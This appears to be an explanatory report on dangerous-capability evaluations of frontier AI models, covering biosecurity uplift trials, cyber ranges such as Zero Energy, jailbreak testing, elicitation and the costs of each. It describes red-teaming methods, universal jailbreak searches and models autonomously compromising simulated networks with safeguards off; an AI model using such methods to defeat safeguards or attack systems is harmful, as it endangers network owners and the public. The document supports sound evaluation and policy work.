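# Who pays for dangerous-capability evaluations, and how their cost shapes frontier AI development

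## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and who runs them

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these tests concern chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research. Developers, the companies that train AI models, use the results to decide whether to release a model and how strong its safeguards should be. Governments use the results to prepare for what new models make possible.

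The practice took its present shape in September 2023, when frontier developers (those that train the most capable models) began to publish safety policies setting out which abilities would worry them and how they would test for them. By December 2025, twelve developers had such a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates models. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, defined in advance, at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the developer added safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds, in the version of its policy that METR compared, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluations provide evidence of whether a model has reached a threshold.

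### Benchmarks, red-teaming and audits

An ordinary benchmark is a standard set of problems that yields a score, so that people can compare models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a score of 98% on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. That score measures how well the model does mathematics, not whether it could help someone grow a pathogen. A benchmark score is evidence about danger only once someone has identified how the ability it measures could lead to harm. Developers often use benchmarks of laboratory biology as a cheap first screen for dangerous capabilities. If a new model scores consistently lower than an older one already judged safe to release, the developer may reasonably stop testing there. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry-led Frontier Model Forum, describes this as a common approach.

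In red-teaming, skilled people or other models try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model or defeat its safeguards. Much of this work tests the safeguards. On a set of "jailbreak" tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A high refusal rate doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, so capability tests often run with the safeguards off. Red-teaming can also explore capability directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses experts to test both safeguards and capabilities, as its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains.

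An audit is broader than either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. An auditor would look at how the company protects its models from theft, how it uses them internally and how its managers make safety decisions. A developer could pass an audit even if its model did badly on a dangerous-capability evaluation, as long as the company had handled the result properly. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that such audits did not yet exist, though they counted one or two early reviews as first steps.

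### One evaluation from start to finish

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, is a useful example. It covers three OpenAI models that the institute tested in Zero Energy, a cyber range its staff had built. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which testers measure a model's hacking ability.

A dangerous-capability evaluation begins with a threat model, which describes how an AI model could lead to real harm, including who the attacker is, what that person already knows and which steps are hard. The evaluator's staff write it with relevant specialists, such as biologists or security engineers. The details often depend on secret information about real attackers, which gives government bodies an advantage over other evaluators. The choice of attacker affects even small parts of the test, such as the prompts. If the concern is a novice,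 AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between real novices and AI systems.

Specialists and software engineers then turn the threat model into tasks. They can't safely test whether a model would help someone start a real epidemic, so they use proxies. The Frontier Model Forum describes two main approaches. Designers can test a single skill that experts believe holds most attackers back, such as carrying out laboratory procedures, or they can simulate a long stretch of the attack from beginning to end. In biology, the simulation may be an uplift study, an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without a model's help. In cybersecurity, a common exercise is "capture the flag", where designers hide a piece of text in a computer system and the model has to find it. Zero Energy was a harder test. It imitated a company network whose security design had been reviewed,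 and AISI planted no route in, so a model had to find one itself.

Evaluators need a point of comparison to interpret a model's score. For a human baseline, they recruit experts or beginners, depending on the threat model, to attempt the same tasks. The result can change with how long participants get, whether they may use the internet and how the evaluator motivates them. Where people are too slow or too expensive to recruit, evaluators can use older models instead. For example, AISI ran GPT-5.6 Sol through Zero Energy alongside the two newer models.

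The evaluator also needs access to the model, which only the developer can provide before release. Brundage and colleagues sort access into levels. With black-box access, testers send questions and read the answers, as any customer could. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and white-box access opens up the trained model itself. A developer can also supply a "helpful-only" version, which has weaker safeguards or none. Most outsiders get black-box access, and those who get a model before launch rarely get it more than a few weeks ahead. AISI tested models on Zero Energy with cyber safeguards disabled, so its results describe what the models can do, which may be much more than the public can get them to do.

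Elicitation means prompting, equipping and tuning a model so that a test shows the most it can do. If testers do too little of it, a low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that they asked badly. Engineers on the evaluation team rewrite prompts, adjust settings, give the model extra training on similar problems and build scaffolding, which is software that lets it use tools, manage files and recover from errors. They keep the practice problems separate from the test problems, since a model that had already seen the test would look more capable than it is. In its early lessons, AISI admitted it had a long way to go before it could say it was nearing the ceiling a well-motivated attacker would reach, so a model's failure on a test is weaker evidence than its success.

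The runs mostly require computing. Models behave differently from one attempt to the next, so testers repeat each task where they can. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. Tests that depend on people can be repeated much less often, and AISI's experts usually tried each red-teaming scenario once. To save time, AISI planned its testing in tiers. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. Full expert red-teaming and uplift studies, which can take several weeks, follow only if the earlier tiers find something worrying.

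Grading is trivial when software can check the result, such as a captured flag or a multiple-choice answer. Open-ended answers are more laborious to grade. Domain experts write a marking scheme, a language model applies it, and the evaluators calibrate the model's marks against those of human experts.

Under the companies' own policies, the developer judges whether a model's scores put it over a threshold. OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, "Critical", applies to a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or that can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. Irregular, a private evaluator, tested the same model. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100%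 on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and concludes that attackers using the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which are central to the threshold. OpenAI's statement and Irregular's findings are compatible, and which of them should trigger extra safeguards is a policy question that test scores cannot settle.

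In the last step, the developer usually publishes a system card, a document describing a new model's abilities and risks, and some outside evaluators publish their own accounts. Brundage and colleagues found these reports sparse and uneven. Some system cards mention outside testers without naming them, and confidential contracts often limit what the testers may disclose. AISI publishes more than most. For example, it added in a blog post accompanying the Zero Energy results that no defenders had been active on the network and that a setup error had given the models extra starting access.

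### The three kinds of evaluator

Developers do much of this work themselves. Their own teams can test a model during training as well as before release, and have more computing power, staff and specialised tools than outsiders do. But these teams work for the company that wants to sell the model. The Frontier Model Forum says developers should consider separating the duties of the people who build models from those of the people who assess them.

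A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside both the developer and government. Besides METR and Irregular, the better-known ones include Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and SecureBio, which works on biological risk. Most are non-profits with a narrow speciality, but larger firms have begun to enter the field. In 2026 Anthropic joined with the consultancy Accenture to create an evaluation practice (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

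A public evaluation institute is a government body that tests models. AISI, part of the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is the largest of those with published staff figures. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). Nine countries and the European Commission belonged to an international network of such bodies, set up in 2024, whose members have run some tests jointly.

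The field of outside evaluators is small. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time employees working on the safety of frontier AI. They used public information, which showed roughly 21 to 50 staff at METR, 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, and more than 100 technical staff at AISI. CAISI is much smaller. Those numbers add up to about 140 to 170 people, so the rest of the estimate covers organisations for which they gave no count. The estimate is rough, and new funding and new firms have entered the field since. Still, Brundage and colleagues doubted that the field could immediately meet demand if all frontier developers asked for the most thorough kind of audit. Researchers also move between developers and evaluators, and industry and safety officials told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble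 for trusted AI cops*, that the field has always been close-knit.

Most outside access is voluntary. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier research to note that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a small group of companies. At the start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had standing relationships with outside evaluators and government institutes. Google DeepMind used outside testers but said less about them, while practices at Meta, Mistral and xAI varied more. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese model that a third party had tested before release.

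In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies, with privileges like those of employees. This could let outsiders see more, but it is still only a promise, and the companies could narrow its terms. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported many open questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. Some legal duties are coming, including yearly outside audits of large developers in Illinois from 2028. For now, developers in most places can refuse further access to an evaluator whose findings embarrass them.

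### Fixed, per-model and per-run costs

Each step above costs money, and the costs fall into three kinds. Fixed costs, such as building a cyber range, stay the same however many models are tested or however large the developer is. Per-model costs recur for each new model and cover elicitation, expert review and reporting. Per-run costs recur each time a test runs and consist mainly of computing.

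A developer with a billion users can spread the cost of a dangerous-capability evaluation over far more sales than a start-up can, and evaluations don't happen unless someone pays for them. Who should pay, and how does the cost affect safety and competition among developers?

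## What biosecurity and cyber evaluations cost to build and run

The three kinds of cost combine in a simple formula. Let F be the fixed cost of building a set of tests, m the cost of preparing and assessing one model, M the number of models, r the cost of one run and R the total number of runs. The total cost is then:

C = F + mM + rR

The average cost per model is F/M + m + r(R/M). Only F/M reliably falls as more models take the same tests. If a suite cost $500,000 to build, F/M would fall from $500,000 for one model to $50,000 for ten.

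R can be much larger than the number of tasks, because testers repeat each task over several attempts and under different conditions. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an academic set of simulated networks, gives models three attempts at each task, counts one success as a pass, and varies the hints it provides. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 32% of tasks at the lowest level of hints and 46% with more concrete ones. A test with 40 tasks, three attempts at each and two levels of hints would require 240 runs per model.

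It isn't always obvious how many versions of a model need testing. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had evaluated on cyber tasks. The other version, Claude Fable 5, has filters that detect cyber requests and pass them to an older model, so it performs about as well as the older model on those tasks. Anthropic needed results for both versions to know what customers could do with each.

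Developers seldom publish the total cost of an evaluation. They more often disclose an input, such as the number of experts, though inconsistently. The available figures are of three kinds, which differ in reliability. Disclosed figures come from the organisation that did or funded the work, estimated figures are approximations from someone close to it, and inferred figures are calculated from published inputs, often with an assumed wage or price.

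### Biosecurity: from question sets to the laboratory

In the cheaper evaluations, experts write questions and software marks the answers. The Frontier Model Forum listed two that developers commonly used in 2025: LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which covers knowledge that might also interest an attacker. Almost all of the cost is fixed. Once the questions exist, running 500 of them ten times each, at 5,000 tokens an attempt, would use 25 million tokens (the word fragments by which developers bill). At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost an estimated $125.

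Building a test costs far more than running it. In a call for proposals in early 2025, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy expected to give evaluation projects between $0.2 million and $5 million each, over six months to two years. This disclosed range covered several kinds of research, so it is only a rough guide to the price of a question set. An earlier round of Open Philanthropy grants had helped produce LAB-Bench and Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. The British and American institutes drew on both when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, so one round of grants helped two governments test models from two developers.

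Question sets also become less useful as models improve. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores of 0.79 to 1.00 across models on long virology tasks. A test on which every model does well can still identify a weak model, but it can't distinguish a strong model from a dangerous one, so someone has to pay F again.

Expert red-teaming costs more to repeat because people must redo the work for each model. AISI has described a middle tier of testing that takes one to two weeks and includes manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming. Anthropic used two experts in chemical weapons defence to red-team Mythos Preview for chemical risk. Assuming each worked full-time for two weeks at $200 an hour, their fees would have come to $32,000.

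A desk-based uplift study falls in the same middle range. Participants write a plan or look for information, and experts mark the results. Participants don't need a laboratory and can often work from home. Most public studies with human participants have been of this kind. The notes on Mythos Preview describe a virology uplift trial in which participants using that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group, which had no model, to 0.68 for "agentic" use of Mythos Preview. Each extra comparison needs more participants and more marking. The trial is good evidence that the newer model helped more, but it can't show whether anyone could have carried out their plan in a laboratory.

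That requires a laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest so far, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus, using materials chosen to be safe. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, and no human guidance. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

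Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. People with AI did better at one task, growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, but this fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely for those models and users, but the result is consistent with anything from slight harm to more than a doubling of the likelihood of success.

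The Frontier Model Forum, the pandemic-prevention non-profit Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the study. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* had described it as one of the most comprehensive studies of its kind in length and number of participants. Hong and colleagues disclose that participants received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing, but give neither the rates nor a total cost.

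Participants attended an average of 37 sessions, or about 22,600 participant-hours in total (inferred). At an assumed $20 an hour, their wages would have been about $450,000. This estimate excludes the laboratory, which ran two shifts a day with a separate space for each group, and the laptops, phones, reagents and DNA sequencing. It also excludes the study's staff, including an independent statistician and two couriers who carried samples without revealing which group had produced them. The total cost was probably well above the wages, although some of these inputs may have been free or discounted.

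Even this much spending did not buy a clear answer, because so few people finished. The number of participants a trial needs in each group is roughly:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups. The constants a and b depend on how much risk of a false alarm or a missed effect the researchers will accept, and for this trial they were 1.645 and 1.282. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. Those rates give about 72 people per group, close to the planned 75. If AI instead doubled the internet group's actual success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, detecting the effect would take about 350 people per group. With the same attendance and assumed wage, participants alone would cost about $2 million (inferred).

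Longer trials or easier tasks could raise the success rate and bring this number down. Hong and colleagues suggest longer trials, and larger pilot studies to predict success rates better. But a longer trial needs more hours from each person, and an easier task may stop resembling the threat, so it remains expensive to show that a model gives little help with something most people fail at anyway.

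Most of this cost recurs with each new model, because a second trial could reuse the protocol and some equipment but would need new participants. Active Site spread the cost by letting people use models from three developers in one trial, and it added new releases as they came out, including GPT-5 on day 28. The result is a reasonable estimate of how much the AI available that summer could help a novice, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one model. A developer that needs to assess its own model before release would have to run a separate trial or rely on weaker evidence.

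AISI has suggested a way to turn some of this into a fixed cost. Human studies can show which level of capability is worrying, and evaluators can then use cheap automated tests to watch for that level in later models. But the automated tests may not predict what human studies would find. Models outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks before the Active Site trial began, yet they gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. A developer relying on benchmarks alone would probably have overestimated the danger from novices in 2025. Benchmarks could now underestimate it if newer models are easier for beginners to use, or if people connect them to tools that automate laboratory work. Someone would have to repeat the trial to find out.

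### The price of a human baseline

The control group in an uplift study provides the human baseline and accounts for a large part of the cost. Half of Active Site's participants had no access to AI. Their results are still useful for evaluating later models, but comparing them with a new group of AI users would lose the benefit of random assignment, since the two groups might differ in skill, motivation or pay.

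Automated tests also need human baselines, which become more expensive as the tasks get harder. Open Philanthropy wanted tasks that would take world-class experts days or more, and often wanted results for both professionals and novices, with proper tools, training and incentives. If three experts each spent three eight-hour days on each of 20 tasks, the baseline would take 1,440 hours of skilled work, or $216,000 at an assumed $150 an hour (inferred). Participants can also fail because they are unmotivated or inattentive. AISI noted that evaluators must decide whether to pay participants for doing well and whether to check that they are attentive. Both measures add to the cost.

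Some claims about a model's abilities require testing more people than others. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with the top of the American labour market for machine learning in biology, on a task that involved predicting what biological sequences do. The model's average performance was above the 75th percentile but did not consistently reach the 90th. In a sample of only ten specialists, the 90th percentile would depend on the best one or two, so estimating it reliably requires many more.

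A human baseline is a fixed cost because people's results on a test don't change when a new model arrives, but a new test needs a new baseline. Comparing a new model with an older one avoids this cost and shows whether the new model is better. However, it is hard to say how much the improvement matters unless at least one of the models has also been compared with people.

### Cyber: hidden flags and simulated networks

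Cyber evaluations avoid much of this expense because the target is already software. Engineers can copy a capture-the-flag task as often as they like, and a program can check the answer. The main costs are engineers' time and, for harder tasks, human baselines. The hardest tasks in Cybench take people days to solve.

Like biology questions, these tasks become less useful for measuring progress as models improve. Irregular divides its tests into single-skill challenges and longer scenarios. On the single-skill challenges in finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for evading detection was 52%, almost the same as the older model's 51%, so the evasion tests can still measure improvement.

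For each new model, evaluators also have to pay for elicitation. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and at first only Claude Mythos succeeded. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness (scaffolding) then closed the gap, so the first ranking had understated what an attacker could do with the weaker models. The case also suggests that elicitation need not be very expensive. A harness that works for many models is close to a fixed cost, but the cost of one that engineers must tune for each model belongs under m.

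Cyber ranges cost more to build because their designers have to reproduce a working company network, including its defences. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a series of harder ranges since April 2026, when a model first completed an earlier, easier one. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The American security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

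Some of that labour went into details a user of the range would barely notice. The simulated company has separate corporate, management and research sections, and its defences include single sign-on, protected internal traffic and security software on individual machines. Engineers had to make all of this work together on simulated computers, and they didn't always succeed. AISI turned off one Windows security feature because it did not run well in the simulation, and the setup error that gave the models extra access was in the network's router.

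Running the test was cheap by comparison. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives median figures for a successful run. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheapest run cost about $50 and took 5 hours 18 minutes. The dollar amounts are estimated model usage costs.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test took five months to build and five hours to pass. Some news coverage compared the two figures as if they measured the same feat. Neither figure shows how long a human attacker would have needed.

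The comparison still illustrates how much more an evaluation can cost to build than to run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Multiplying these run counts by each model's median cost per run gives about $2,000 and $4,700 respectively, or $6,700 in total. These inferred totals are rough because medians are not averages. If one engineer had built the whole range in five months, at an assumed $10,000 a month including overheads, the labour would have cost $50,000, more than seven times as much as all those runs. A team of several people and an outside firm would have cost far more.

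The $168 covers the model's tokens, but it also leaves out the cost of hosting the network and watching for faults. One of GPT-6 Astra's runs ended early when unrelated infrastructure failed. Constantin reported that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. Twelve runs of about 15 hours each take roughly 185 hours in total, too long to fit into four days one after another, so AISI must have run several copies of the network at once (inferred). Each copy needs its own computing resources.

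A more realistic test would also cost more per run. No security team was defending Zero Energy, and putting one human defender on watch for a median run, at an assumed $100 an hour, would have added $1,540, about nine times the cost of the model. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which would require an uplift study with recruited, paid participants. The price was low because AISI tested only whether a model working alone could take over part of a network that had automated defences but no security team, though the result on that question was unusually clear.

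Failures are harder to interpret and can easily become more expensive. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but AISI acknowledged that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. To make a convincing case that a model can't do something, testers have to keep paying for more attempts and better elicitation, and they can never be certain that the next attempt will fail.

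The biology and cyber evaluations differ most in token use. The heaviest AI user in Active Site's trial used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. Even if all 77 people in the AI group had used that many, the total would have been about 108 million, less than GPT-6.2 Astra used in two median runs on Zero Energy (this comparison is inferred, and the two studies may count tokens differently). Computing was a trivial part of the trial's cost. At the assumed wage of $20 an hour, a participant with average attendance would have earned about $3,000, nearly 18 times the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run.

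AISI had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for much longer, but the models solved it the first time they tried. The institute still plans to use it on other developers' models, which would spread the fixed cost further. It is also planning a new version that tests models separately from outside the network and from a foothold inside it. This version will take more work to build, and it will need twice as many runs if AISI keeps the same number of attempts per model for each starting point.

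### Unpublished vulnerabilities

Some cyber tests need zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. If testers use a published flaw instead, the model's training data may have included a description of it, and a success might reflect only memorization. Zero-days also matter because OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, described earlier, refers to them directly.

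EquiStamp, a third-party evaluator, was asked to build a "hard mode" version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws, known as zero-days. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about zero-days on the exploit market. A single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments, which push up the price. This is a would-be buyer's estimate, so actual prices may differ. At that rate, the flaws alone for a ten-flaw benchmark would cost $0.5 million to $1 million (inferred).

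A zero-day bought for an evaluation might not remain one for long, because security researchers normally report a flaw to the software's maker, who fixes it and often publishes the details. If the evaluator keeps the flaw secret to preserve the test, everyone who uses the software remains exposed. Buying the flaw also sends money to a market that supplies attackers. A public evaluation institute might avoid buying flaws by borrowing ones its government already knows about, but it would still have to decide whether to report them.

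One cheaper substitute is to have the model use the open internet to find new flaws, which one AI company told Canal its model could do by itself. This saves the purchase price, but testers no longer know in advance where the flaws are. Specialists therefore have to check each flaw the model reports, which moves the cost from F to r. The test would also involve attacking software that people depend on.

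Another approach is to use flaws that became public too recently for the model to have learned about them in training. OpenAI did something like this with ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original version and 39% on one rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The rebuilt test can again distinguish between models, and its designers didn't have to buy exploits. But it won't stay useful for long, because the next model may well have been trained on data from those three months. Counting its construction as a one-off cost would be misleading, since the designers may have to rebuild it for every generation of models.

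### What system cards reveal about inputs

System cards report scores much more fully than the work behind them. The disclosure that two chemical experts tested Mythos Preview is fairly precise by the standards of the field, but the cost also depends on how long they worked and what they charged. To estimate m for a new model, an outsider would need the hours worked by each kind of specialist, the number of participants in each uplift study, the amount of computing used and the days of access that outside testers received. Developers rarely publish all of these together.

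The available figures can be hard to convert into dollar costs. Puresource News reported that a bug bounty programme for Claude Fable 5 logged over 1,000 hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak, a single trick that would defeat the model's safeguards across many requests. At $100 an hour, that time would be worth about $100,000, but bug bounties usually pay for flaws found, not for time. If the testers found little, Anthropic may have paid much less, and the rest of their work would have been unpaid. The hours also measure only testing of the safeguards, so they don't show how much Anthropic spent finding out what the model could do without them.

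Testing done for earlier releases can lower the cost of testing later ones. OpenAI has described combining internal and external jailbreak testing with regression tests, which check whether GPT-6 Astra resists attacks found in previous testing periods. Once a person has discovered an attack, software can try it on every later model. Discovering that attack, the expensive part of red-teaming, then becomes a fixed cost, although people still have to look for new attacks.

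The table sorts the main inputs by cost type and shows how much is known about each.

| Cost type | Biosecurity | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Questions, marking schemes, trial protocols and human baselines. Evaluation grants of $0.2 million to $5 million, covering many kinds of project (disclosed) | Capture-the-flag tasks, ranges and human baselines. Five months to build Zero Energy (disclosed), or $50,000 if one engineer had done it alone (inferred). Zero-days at $50,000 to $100,000 each (estimated) |
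| Per-model | Expert red-teaming, with two chemical experts for Mythos Preview (disclosed). Trial participants, with about 22,600 hours at Active Site, or $450,000 at an assumed $20 an hour (inferred) | Elicitation, expert review and reporting. Safeguard testing, with over 1,000 hours in the Fable 5 bug bounty (disclosed) |
| Per-run | About $125 to put 500 questions to a model ten times each (inferred) | Median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, for model usage only (estimated) |

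## How rising costs change what gets tested

A single run of an automated test is usually cheap. An evaluation is expensive because it needs many runs, and the runs get longer as models improve. For one model, the running cost is:

cost of runs = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token + grading

Suppose a suite has 100 tasks, and a model gets ten attempts at each with five million tokens per attempt. That uses 5 billion tokens, which cost $50,000 at $10 per million. With 50 million tokens per attempt, the same suite costs $500,000. Grading adds almost nothing if software checks the answers. If an expert spent 15 minutes on each of the 1,000 answers, at an assumed $100 an hour, grading would add $25,000.

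Ten dollars per million tokens is a high price for this kind of work. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168 for 73.1 million tokens, or about $2.30 per million (inferred). In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so a thousand of them would cost about $10,000. The example is therefore a better guide to how costs grow than to what a particular test costs today.

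### Why stronger models cost more to test

Evaluators cap how many tokens a model may use, but until late 2025 the cap rarely mattered. Models lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget usually didn't help. AISI and Irregular then gave older and newer models much larger budgets on some of their private hacking tasks. The newer models made good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators usually allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

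In those tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At the same rate, two more doublings would add about 11 points and raise the cost of the larger suite above from $500,000 to $2 million.

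Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any model used to solve it, across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. Token use grew as human time to the power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, and AISI has checked it only in these two fields.

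A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. No model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones, a cyber range that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete hacking tasks up to an estimated 2 hours long 80% of the time. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens increased that length to about 14 hours. An evaluator who kept the old cap to save money would have underestimated the length of task the strongest models could handle by a factor of about seven.

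Some evaluators keep paying for a test until the model's score stops rising. The philosopher Toby Ord asked METR what its tests cost and learned that it runs models well past that point, because it wants its headline results to show the best a model can do at any price. This is a sound way to find a model's limit, but few organisations can afford it across many tasks.

More spending doesn't always reveal more ability. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget. Extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Poorly chosen scaffolding, the software around a model, can also waste money. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a web-browsing test on which one combination of model and scaffolding scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171.

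Evaluators have less control over the price of the model itself. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested models on long AI research tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 cost an average of $89.90 per task and GPT-5.5 cost $16.50, though their best scores over three attempts were close, at 0.790 and 0.772. An evaluator who needs to know what Opus 4.7 can do can't switch to the cheaper model, as a customer could.

### The same ability soon becomes cheap

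The cost of testing the newest models is rising, while the cost of using any given level of ability is falling. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, put the fall at between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with the price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions as one example. Cottier was unsure whether such rapid falls would continue. Cottier also thought that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year.

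AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, provides more recent figures for hacking. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The best one AISI tested, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, the lag was six to ten months.

The fall in price depended heavily on the task. On short tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, while Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, cost $12.50. Some of this 45-fold difference may reflect the two companies' pricing rather than technical progress. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 for an estimated $46 per 100 million tokens, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5. Over about seven months, that is equivalent to a roughly threefold fall per year (inferred), well below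 the bottom of Cottier's range. DeepSeek's model cost $1.19 for the same number of tokens but didn't get as far. Long attacks seem to be getting cheaper much more slowly than short tasks, though this rests on one cyber range, The Last Ones, and a few models.

Delaying an evaluation until prices fall is a poor way to save money. If prices fell ninefold a year, the $500,000 evaluation would cost about $167,000 after six months. By then, an open-weight model might have the same ability, with safeguards that users could remove. Defenders would have missed the chance to prepare while only a few companies controlled the ability, and nobody could recall the model, whatever the evaluation found.

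Attackers also need far fewer runs than evaluators. An attacker can stop after one success, while an evaluator who wants a reliable success rate has to pay for many attempts on many tasks. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that testing can rule out misuse only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding what a model can do. They write that evaluators have essentially no advantage over attackers once a model's weights are public. Evaluators have their best chance of an advantage before the weights are released, when testing costs the most.

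### Tests wear out

A test saturates when the best models solve nearly all of it, and someone then has to build a harder one. If a test suite costs F and stays useful for L years, its annual cost is F/L. A $500,000 suite costs $100,000 a year if it lasts five years, but about $667,000 a year if it lasts nine months.

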